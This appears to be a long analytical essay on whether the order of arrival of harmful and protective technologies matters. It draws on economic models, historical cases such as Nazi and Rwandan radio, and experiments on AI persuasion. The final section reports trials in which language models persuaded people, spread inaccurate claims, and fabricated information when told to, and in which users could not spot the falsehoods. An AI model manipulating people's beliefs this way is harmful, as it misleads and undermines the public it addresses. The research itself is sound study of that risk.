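The threshold model simply assumes that the larger group attracts people from the smaller one. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) shows how ordinary choices can produce this attraction. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, other drivers join it, and eventually everyone drives there, even if the other side would have been better.

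In his formal model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Each buyer chooses once, when his old machine wears out. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. An observer knows everything except the order in which the buyers arrive. While A and B have similar numbers of adopters, buyers follow their own preferences, and A's lead goes up or down by one at random. If A's lead grows large enough, the benefit of joining the majority outweighs any preference for B, and everyone buys A from then on.

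Suppose, for illustration, that a technology wins the market once it leads by ten buyers. From an even start, each technology wins half the time. If A starts five buyers ahead, its chance of winning rises to (5 + 10)/20, or 75%. If winning takes a lead of 100, the same head start raises A's chance only to 52.5%. Arriving first therefore matters when the early users it brings make up a large part of the lead needed to win.

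The better technology can lose even when all buyers have the same tastes. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more valuable to the next buyer, so nobody chooses B. After twenty adoptions A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 68 after the same number.

None of this happens if a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, for example because it runs short of some input. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a formal restatement, explains that the market then cannot get stuck in any state. Any lead tends to correct itself, and early accidents stop mattering.

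*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the theory, adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. It also concludes that standard taxes or subsidies cannot easily change the outcome. Once A is far ahead, a small discount on B achieves nothing because it doesn't offset all of A's advantage.

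Arthur's assumptions fit some AI tools badly. In his model, buyers cannot delay their choice or switch later, and nobody owns the technologies or cuts their price to win customers. But a newsroom can switch fact-checking tools in an afternoon, unless its archives and working habits depend on the old one. Arthur's two technologies also do the same job, so his model fits a choice between a reliable and an unreliable fact-checking tool better than it fits a tool for detecting deception and a tool for deceiving people, which have different users and purposes.

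A critical account of lock-in published by FindLaw defines the term more strictly, applying it only when people stay with something inferior even though they know of a better alternative and switching would not cost much. By that standard, people who keep a mediocre fact-checker because replacing it would be expensive are not locked in, but its early arrival would still have shaped what they believe.

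### When both sides grow stronger

A detector and a lying machine will both improve after they arrive, and equal improvement could still shift the balance between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. They model a conflict with a *contest success function*, a formula that calculates the attacker's expected degree of success from each side's investment.

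One of their models concerns hidden flaws in software. A program has N flaws, and each unit of effort a side spends finds it another flaw at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, with neither above N, the expected number of usable flaws is A(N − D)/N. With ten flaws, that number is 0.9 when each side spends one unit, 2.5 at five units each, 0.9 again at nine, and zero at ten. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker until each side is spending five units, and help the defender after that.

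Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. A small army cannot guard a whole border, so an attacker of equal size can concentrate its troops and break through at a weak point. When both armies are large enough, the defender has no weak points left.

Both models consist of a single round in which the two sides invest at once, so neither deals with order. Setting the defender's effort to zero shows the effect of a gap in which the attacker works alone. An attacker with five units of effort can then expect five usable flaws, compared with 2.5 against an active defender. With nine units, he can expect nine flaws, compared with only 0.9. So a gap does the most harm when the missing defence would have been almost complete. If the best detector would catch only a few lies, people lose little by getting it late.

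The defender eventually wins because the number of flaws is finite and no new ones appear. But people can keep inventing false claims, so detection of falsehoods in general may never reach the stage at which growth favours the defender. Defenders can finish a narrower task, such as recording where every photograph in a newspaper came from.

Another assumption is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that the defender does better if both tend to find the same flaws. Such overlap may become common when both sides use the same general AI model, since the defender can use it to find the same weaknesses that an attacker finds with it. Research on how often attackers and defenders find the same software flaws was inconclusive when Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote.

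### Changing the speed and changing the order

Instead of changing the order in which technologies arrive, a government could speed up or slow down all of them together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up is usually safer. In their basic model, each level of technology has its own hazard, and the risk a society runs at that level is the hazard multiplied by the time it spends there. Faster progress lowers this risk by shortening that time. Permanent stagnation is the worst policy, because the hazard never goes away and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Faster progress also reduces the loss in the exposure model. If both technologies arrive twice as fast, the three-year gap between them shrinks to eighteen months and the loss falls from 4.4% to 2.2%.

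Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. If governments choose well, the hazard rises while people are poor and new technologies are tempting, and falls once people have more to lose. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In their simulation, the chance of long-run survival from today is about 65%. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

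This result applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up equally. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard at time t is the danger of technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², which represents policies and tools that improve on a fixed schedule. If the danger grows as the square root of (1 + t), the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is exp(−2), or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. In the exposure model, bringing only the harmful technology forward by a year lengthens the gap to four years and raises the loss from 4.4% to 5.8%.

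Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper mostly recommends speed, but it is compatible with differential technological development. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of technological development.

The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. Doubling the pace of development halves the length of the dangerous period, so the total risk stays the same if the yearly risk doubles, but doubles if the yearly risk quadruples. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

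Much of this optimism depends on governments responding sensibly to danger. A commenter in a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. If so, wealth alone would not reduce the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

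*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) deals directly with order, though for superintelligence rather than narrow AI. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work lowers the chance by about one percentage point. Based on Toby Ord's estimates, natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers that build up over time add only about 0.003% a year. If there were no other dangers, waiting would clearly be safer, but Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risks from future technologies come to about 8% over the century.

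Building superintelligence before those technologies, the order Bostrom preferred, might mean bringing it forward. McAleese calls this "reordering" and warns that it leaves less time for alignment work. His figures allow a rough calculation of when the harm exceeds the benefit. Suppose the risk from AI would have fallen to 30% by the normal date, and a safe superintelligence would remove the entire 8% risk from the other technologies. If those technologies come first, the chance of surviving everything is 0.92 × 0.70, or 64.4%. Building superintelligence first gives the same chance if the risk from AI is 35.6%, which is 5.6 points higher than at the normal date. If alignment work lowers that risk by one point a year, bringing superintelligence forward by more than about five and a half years would do more harm than good. At half a point a year, the limit is about eleven years.

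McAleese prefers differential technological development, which improves the order without taking time away from alignment. He expects the necessary coordination to be difficult.

### How long a gap could last

All of these calculations depend on how long the gap is. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. It is unclear whether anyone could achieve a gap that long.

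Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe one source of such a period. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time, so small groups can eventually match what large companies could do earlier. The same savings let the large companies move further ahead, so they usually discover dangerous abilities first and can build defences before those abilities spread.

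In their example of falling costs, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. If the cost of a dangerous ability fell at the same rate, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would acquire it about three and a half years after the leader. The delay could be much shorter if the leader published the model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained system, because others could then use the model without training their own. In some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that a few years with a better model would not be enough for defenders.

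Slowing research on the harmful technology could also provide more time, but perhaps less than people expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for when developers reach a milestone if they devote a constant share of their growing resources to research. Suppose resources grow at a continuous rate of 50% a year, progress is proportional to the resources spent on research, and a milestone is four years away. Halving the share spent on research delays the milestone by only about fifteen months, because the remaining half keeps growing. Under these assumptions, the cut would delay even a very distant milestone by less than seventeen months.

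### Conditions for a large effect

Each condition for a large effect has an opposite that makes order matter less.

| Order matters a great deal if | Order matters little if |
|---|---|
| the gap is long compared with the time people need to adapt | people adapt, or the other technology arrives, before much harm occurs |
| the harmful technology does severe damage that the missing protection would have prevented | the damage is mild, or the protection would have worked badly |
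| beliefs reinforce themselves once the society crosses a threshold | beliefs drift back to their earlier level |
| someone makes an irreversible decision during the gap | people can postpone or correct the important decisions |
| early tools determine which later tools people adopt | users judge each new tool afresh and switch easily |

A large effect doesn't require all five, because one fatal decision is enough. But a threshold causes harm only if the gap lasts long enough for beliefs to fall too far for the detector to correct, and early tools can shape later adoption only if people already depend on them when the alternatives appear.

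The conditions also interact. Slow adoption of a detector lengthens the gap, but a severe harm might shorten it, because frightened people may buy a detector they would otherwise have ignored. So a mild harm that nobody notices could last longer and do more total damage than a severe one.

### Quantities that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how much bad information adds to the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, so researchers would have to estimate it from smaller disasters and near misses. The exposure model depends on this number, and its result for a three-year gap varied almost sixtyfold between two guesses at it. McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year for alignment work is also a guess, and his comparison of waiting with reordering depends on it.

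Experiments can measure how far a persuasive machine shifts the views of people who talk to it and how quickly the effect fades. This gives partial evidence about how much a society's reliance on sound sources would drop and how quickly it would recover. The society-wide change is harder to estimate because people also influence one another. Nobody knows how large an early lead a fact-checking tool would need before its rivals could no longer catch up.

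Whether a threshold exists would be particularly hard to establish. If nearly everyone relies on sound sources and a small wave of lies reduces that share, it recovers smoothly and at almost the same speed in the models with and without a threshold. A long record of recoveries from small shocks therefore cannot rule out a threshold at a lower share. To find one by observation, researchers would need at least one society, and preferably several, where the share fell much further.

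## What earlier technologies show about order

The models did not settle whether an early advantage in belief or adoption grows or fades, or how often a gap does lasting damage. Past technologies offer some evidence on both questions. Printing presses and radio signals reached some towns before others, and economists have treated these differences as natural experiments.

### Printing and the Reformation

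Johann Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. When Martin Luther publicly attacked abuses in the Catholic Church in 1517, some cities had had printers for decades while others still had none.

Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, compared cities in Central and Western Europe that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. Large, literate and independent cities attracted printers and may also have been more open to a new religion, so a plain comparison would mislead. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of an early press. Printers spread outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, and he assumed that distance had no other effect on religion. On this assumption, an early press raised a city's chance of being Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560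 and 28.7 points in 1600.

A little over half of the effect therefore remained after seventy years. Rubin's published version (2014) gives at least 29 points for 1600. The abstract of a 2011 draft of *Printing and Protestants* also reports an effect lasting into the nineteenth century, but the later abstracts omit that claim. More cities acquired presses during the sixteenth century, which would narrow the difference between early and late adopters even if printing had changed all of them permanently, so the decline doesn't prove that printing was losing its influence on religion.

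Luther's 30 publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, and sympathetic preachers carried his message to people who could not read. A century earlier, before the press, Jan Hus had attacked similar abuses in Bohemia. His followers held out there, but the movement did not spread across Europe. The contrast fits the idea that order mattered, though other things had changed too. Rubin mentions that the Ottoman threat to Central Europe led the pope and the emperor to make concessions to Luther's generation of reformers.

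In 1460 it would have been hard to predict whom the printing press would help. The Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers. It ordered indulgences, the certificates of forgiveness that Luther later attacked, and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. An adviser who wanted to protect the Church might well have recommended more presses.

Historians disagree about how much printing contributed to the Reformation. Rubin quotes a classic history of the book that calls it "ridiculous" to think the press produced the Reformation. Pettegree and Hall, in *The Reformation and the Book*, accept that books played a crucial part in Germany but doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere. Rubin's estimate also depends on distance from Mainz affecting the Reformation only through printing, which nobody can test directly.

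Printing also spread useful knowledge. In *Information technology and economic change*, Dittmar (2011) counts about 200 cities, out of more than 1,000, where printers set up in the 1400s. He found that these cities grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, although they had no earlier advantage. A likely reason is that printed books taught people arithmetic and bookkeeping they could use in trade. A head start of a few decades in printing was therefore still visible in city sizes a century later.

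Institutions for checking printed claims came much later than the printing press. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, more than two centuries after it. By then, printers had issued many editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual from the 1480s on how to find and convict witches. Journals needed printers, so they could not have come before the press, but they could have followed it sooner.

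This probably would not have saved many accused witches. Europe already had courts to test accusations, but many judges believed in witchcraft and accepted confessions made under torture. Checking claims early does little good if the checkers share the false belief.

### Radio in Germany

In Germany, the order that mattered was who controlled the radio first. Regional companies began broadcasting in 1923 and 1924, and a 1926 regulation kept politics off the air. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, began broadcasting political news that favoured it and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. This lasted until Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Nazis then controlled the radio for the five weeks before the March election, the last in which other parties could compete at all. Hitler, who had never had access to radio before, spoke on it 16 times in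 those weeks.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated how each change affected the Nazi vote. They calculated signal strength in 958 districts from the terrain and the transmitters' location and power, then compared how the vote changed in places with better and worse reception. The Nazis won about 18.2% in September 1930, compared with an estimated 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio.

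The democrats' lead of more than three years gave them no lasting protection, since five weeks of Nazi broadcasts reversed its effect. The Weimar safeguard was control over who could speak on the radio, and that control passed to the next government. The Weimar government had also made the takeover easier in the second half of 1932, when it centralised the regional radio companies and put them under the Ministry of the Interior, so Hitler inherited a network that a single ministry could run.

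Even a difference of 2.9 points was important at that time, because German voters had no way to correct their decision once the Enabling Act let Hitler govern without parliament. The Nazis' nationalist partners won about 8%, which gave the coalition some 52% of the vote. If the 2.9 points had gone to other parties, the coalition would have won about 49%. That might not have stopped Hitler, who had Communist leaders arrested and won the Centre Party's support for the Act.

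The effects of later Nazi broadcasts depended on a town's history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In towns with that history, the broadcasts increased deportations of Jews, which mostly followed denunciations by neighbours, and the number of hostile letters people sent to a Nazi newspaper. In towns without it, the broadcasts reduced both.

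### Radio in Rwanda

In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority set up the radio station RTLM, which quickly became the country's most popular after going on air in July 1993. Only nine months after that first broadcast, the president was assassinated. Extremists then seized the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, and RTLM broadcast calls for their extermination.

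In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated the effect of a Rwandan radio station that called for genocide, using the almost random pattern in which the country's hills block radio signals. He compared reception in each village with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for genocidal violence, and attributes about 51,000 of some 509,000 perpetrators, or 10%, to the station. Much of the effect was indirect. About 6,000 people joined in militia violence because their own village had reception, and another 16,000 because neighbouring villages did. Reception of a different station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

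Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that radio reception is a poor measure of who listened to RTLM. In the 1991 census 34% of households owned a radio, yet by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only 19.8% of people could receive the station. People elsewhere in Africa carried radios to the fields and listened in groups, and one Rwandan militiaman sat on his roof to get a signal and told his neighbours what he heard. Danning also removed reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that it predicted violence just as well in villages outside its training data. He cites another analysis of the same data, grouped by larger districts, that found no significant link between reception and killing.

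These criticisms make the estimate less reliable, but they don't show that the true effect was smaller. If villages without a signal heard the messages anyway, comparing them with villages that had one would miss part of the station's influence.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus concludes that RTLM's effect on the genocide was marginal but real. The killing was nationwide, but the station probably didn't reach the whole country, and the dates when killing began in different regions fit none of his four guesses about its range. He finds good evidence that attacks followed when broadcasters named particular people and places, though the international tribunal that tried the station's founders listed only about ten instances.

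An earlier, trusted source of news might have disproved rumours about Tutsi conspiracies, but not one of RTLM's most dangerous messages, that the new government would not punish people for killing Tutsi, because that message was true. Rwanda had dozens of independent newspapers, though few people in the countryside could read them, and foreign stations such as the BBC were available. On the morning after the assassination, the state station apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported the news. The country had also had a media regulator, but its former director, Ferdinand Nahimana, was one of RTLM's founders.

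### Keyboards and reactors

The QWERTY keyboard went on sale with the Remington typewriter in the 1870s. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) used the keyboard as an example of an inferior technology that survives because it came first. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. Arthur's model of competing technologies describes the same process.

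The evidence that Dvorak's layout is better than QWERTY is weak. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a 1944 US Navy study in which typists who switched to Dvorak became as much as 75% faster. But the study compared Dvorak users' speeds on the first and last days of training, while for QWERTY users it compared averages over the first four and last four days, which makes the QWERTY users' progress look smaller. A government test in 1956 found QWERTY at least as efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the record and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

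The rebuttal is only about whether QWERTY did harm. The layout has still lasted about 150 years, and *Learning Curve Analysis for Alternative Keyboards* mentions the time needed to learn a new layout as one suspected reason. A technology that arrives early can determine what people use for generations, yet do them little harm if the alternatives are no better.

Nuclear reactors are a more serious candidate. In the 1950s engineers could design power reactors around ordinary water (called light water), heavy water, or gas and graphite. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, largely because the reactors were compact, and the first sizeable American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in 1957, grew out of that programme. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that this early experience, followed by government subsidies and cut-price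 sales, gave light water a lead that other designs could not close. France gave up its own gas-and-graphite design in 1969, and light-water reactors now produce most of the world's nuclear power.

Britain's gas-cooled station at Calder Hall began supplying electricity in 1956, a year before the light-water station at Shippingport. Light water's success seems to have depended on how many reactors engineers had built and run, in submarines as well as on land, rather than on the date of the first civilian station.

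Submarine designers chose the light-water reactor to suit submarines, and the world's power stations later adopted it. Nobody knows whether the world lost anything by this. Cowan thought another design might have proved better with the same amount of experience, but no other design got that experience. Light-water reactors melted down at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but graphite reactors also had serious accidents, including the fire at Windscale in 1957 and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986.

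### Nuclear weapons before locks

The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945 and ordered code locks for its weapons in Europe seventeen years later, in 1962. For much of that time, another safeguard gave partial protection. Early bombs had removable cores, which crews stored separately, so a thief or a rogue officer needed both parts. In the later 1950s the armed forces adopted sealed, ready-to-use weapons, which ended this protection before the locks arrived. In 1960 members of a congressional committee visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by a single American sentry.

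As far as anyone knows, nobody set off a nuclear weapon without permission during the seventeen-year gap. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such an event had been 4% a year, the chance of getting through all seventeen years without one would still have been exp(−0.04 × 17), or about 51%. The clean record makes a very high risk unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the risk was small or too large for any sensible government to accept.

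The best-documented close calls were mostly of other kinds. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded that a single simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

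Code locks on nuclear weapons exist mainly to prevent unauthorized use. Preventing accidental detonations required stronger switches and parts that fail safely in a fire, which American laboratories began to fit in the late 1970s. Neither measure would have helped in 1983, when the danger was that leaders with the authority to order the weapons' use would do so by mistake. Delay in one safeguard therefore explains only some of the close calls, and introducing the locks ten years earlier would have left much of the danger in place.

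The military resistance to late locks that Sandberg described also made the period without effective protection longer than the dates of invention suggest.

### Spam before filters

With spam, the harmful technology came first and defences largely caught up later. A marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to about 400 users of an early computer network in 1978, but unwanted bulk email became a general nuisance only in the 1990s. Good filters came roughly a decade after that. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam*, which described a filter that learned from a user's own mail which words were typical of spam. In his tests it missed fewer than five spam messages in a thousand and blocked no legitimate email.

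Spam did damage in the meantime. In a 2003 Pew Internet & American Life Project survey, a quarter of American email users said spam had made them use email less. But most of them did not give up email permanently. By 2015, Google reported that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox.

Spam has continued to do harm. Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including spending on filters and servers. Criminals still use carefully written emails to steal passwords and money. People who run small mail servers also complain that the big companies' filters reject their messages, so filtering may have helped to concentrate email among a few providers. But email remained useful throughout, and nobody had to make an irreversible decision because of spam.

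Defenders against spam had several advantages. Users recognised most spam on sight and could report it with one click, which gave filter designers millions of labelled examples. Spammers had to send the same message to huge numbers of people, and filters could easily detect the repetition. A few mail companies could protect nearly everyone by installing filters, without first persuading each user to trust them.

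AI-generated lies could lack all three features. A victim who believes a lie doesn't report it, a language model can write a different message for every target, and no company can filter what people hear from their friends. Spam is therefore better evidence about AI-written advertising and crude fraud than about persuasion that its targets don't notice.

### Limits of the historical evidence

The best estimates above compare places at the same time, so they miss any effect that all places shared. If radio had made all Germans slightly more willing to accept dictatorship because listeners talked to non-listeners, a comparison between districts would not show it. These comparisons measure the effect of one town getting a technology before another, and the effect of a whole society getting it earlier could be larger or smaller.

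Neighbouring towns also resemble each other for many reasons, so a thousand towns provide much less evidence than a thousand independent cases would. *Historical Persistence and Nazi Legacies in Contemporary Germany* (Pepinsky, 2020) describes work by the economist Morgan Kelly, who showed that this resemblance produces many of the strong correlations between long-ago events and present attitudes. This problem most affects claims that span centuries, such as the link between medieval attacks on Jews and responses to Nazi radio. Estimates that follow the same districts from one election to the next are less vulnerable, because they cancel out whatever stays the same about each district.

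Some of these developments perhaps could not have happened in the opposite order. Separate inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, which suggests that earlier discoveries partly fix the order. Asking what would have happened if journals had preceded the printing press may therefore mean imagining a sequence that was never possible.

These examples are also biased towards memorable cases, so order would probably look less important on average in a fair sample. That sample might also include serious harms that nobody traced back to a delay.

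Existential risk is even harder to judge from history, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so the record contains only gaps that humanity survived. An unauthorised explosion of a single bomb would have left plenty of witnesses, so its absence is some evidence about the risk. The absence of a war that ended civilisation is much weaker evidence, because a society that had suffered one would not be around to study the risk.

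Finally, most of these technologies spread slowly. Presses took fifty years to reach some 200 cities. Fourie estimates in *What is an Incunabulum?* that printers produced about 20 million volumes in that time and almost 200 million in the next century. A third of German households had a radio in 1934, a decade after broadcasting began. Generative AI took far less time to reach a comparable share of American adults. Faster spread may shorten the gap between a harmful tool and its remedy, but it also leaves courts and schools less time to learn.

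The five weeks of Nazi radio in 1933 may be a closer parallel for AI than the first ten years of broadcasting. Listeners already owned receivers, so a change in what the stations broadcast took effect at once. A new kind of persuasion could just as suddenly reach people who already own phones and use AI assistants.

### Which conditions for a large effect have support

The cases best support the idea that a gap is dangerous when someone makes an irreversible decision during it. Five weeks of radio moved a modest number of German votes just before parliament gave up its power. Ten years of spam annoyed far more people but led to no comparable decision. The length of a gap alone predicts little, since there was no known unauthorised explosion in the seventeen years before code locks were introduced.

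There is also good evidence that early tools can determine which later tools people adopt. The QWERTY keyboard and the light-water reactor both kept their lead for decades. But neither case shows that people ended up with something much worse than they could have had. This kind of lock-in depends on users having to retrain or rebuild before they can switch, so it would apply more to an AI system that a court or ministry has built into its procedures than to an app that a user can replace in a minute.

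The threshold in beliefs, which produced the most dramatic results in the models, has the weakest support. The influence of early presses on which cities were Protestant shrank over seventy years, and the pro-democracy effect of German radio did not last once the broadcasts changed. The strongest hint of a threshold is that Nazi propaganda worked in towns with a history of anti-Semitism and backfired elsewhere, as one would expect if communities on different sides of a threshold moved apart. But Adena and colleagues measured these differences while the broadcasts continued, and did not show that the towns would have kept moving apart afterwards.

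The models also left out the risk that a protection will be turned to harmful use, which the German and Rwandan cases illustrate. The Weimar government controlled the airwaves before the Nazis did, and the Nazis used the network it had built to protect democracy to destroy it. Rwanda had a media regulator before it had RTLM, but a man who had once regulated the country's media helped run that station, its most dangerous. An early detector controlled by a single ministry would carry the same risk. A filter that many mail companies run separately is harder for one government to take over, though more organisations have to build it.

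## Experiments on AI that persuades, corrects and detects

Controlled experiments can measure how far one encounter with a persuasive machine moves people's beliefs and how quickly the effect fades. The models of the gap relied on assumed values for both, and the historical cases offer little evidence on either.

### How far AI can move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest trials so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model,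 instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who began by disagreeing.

Some much-feared techniques added little. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. The later stages of training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a free model with only eight billion parameters was as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o. So a group can build a persuasive AI without a leading company's best model, which makes such AI harder to delay.

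The most persuasive models were those that gave the most information. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

An AI model with web search rated 466,769 of those claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

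The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect of this strategy, not the reason it worked. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist David Rand says that lies are no more compelling than truth. But nothing in this strategy keeps the claims accurate, because a persuader that needs a great many facts will run out of good ones.

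Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people, including debaters and canvassers, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.

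| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When held to roughly human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. A rule that slowed chatbots down could therefore remove much of their advantage in a single conversation, but one chatbot could still talk to a million people at once.

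In another trial, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by about 21 pence. So the AI could change what people did with real money, at least when the amounts were small.

The people receiving the claims were poor judges of their accuracy. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Developers of defences can therefore expect few user reports of the kind that helped improve spam filters.

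### How quickly persuasion fades

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The increase in donations had also disappeared when people faced a new choice four and a half months later.

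In the earlier trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. At that rate, only about 0.01% would have remained after ten months, far less than the 15% observed. Comparing different trials is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades within weeks while a small part lasts much longer.

An AI that lied to each person in a single conversation would therefore lose most of its influence before a one-year gap ended. To maintain the change in opinion, it would have to talk to people repeatedly. A companion or assistant that people use every day could do that more easily than a campaign that has to seek them out.

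Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Trials with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles in 2025 found shifts of around 10 points among voters who opposed the AI's candidate. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than the usual effects of video adverts. About a third of the change remained more than a month later.

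Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Real campaigns might hide this, which could make the AI more effective, but they would also have to get people to talk to it. Conversation may also matter less than these trials suggest. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Hackenburg's much larger 2025 trials, however, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

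### Correcting false beliefs

Language models can also argue people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. A control group discussed something unrelated. In the original results, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or roughly 20% of its starting level.

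In the first experiment, the corrections did not fade significantly over two months. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world. The corrections may have lasted better than political persuasion because evidence can refute the claims in conspiracy theories, whereas opinions about taxes or immigration depend partly on values, and people regularly hear new arguments about them. No trial has compared the two directly, though.

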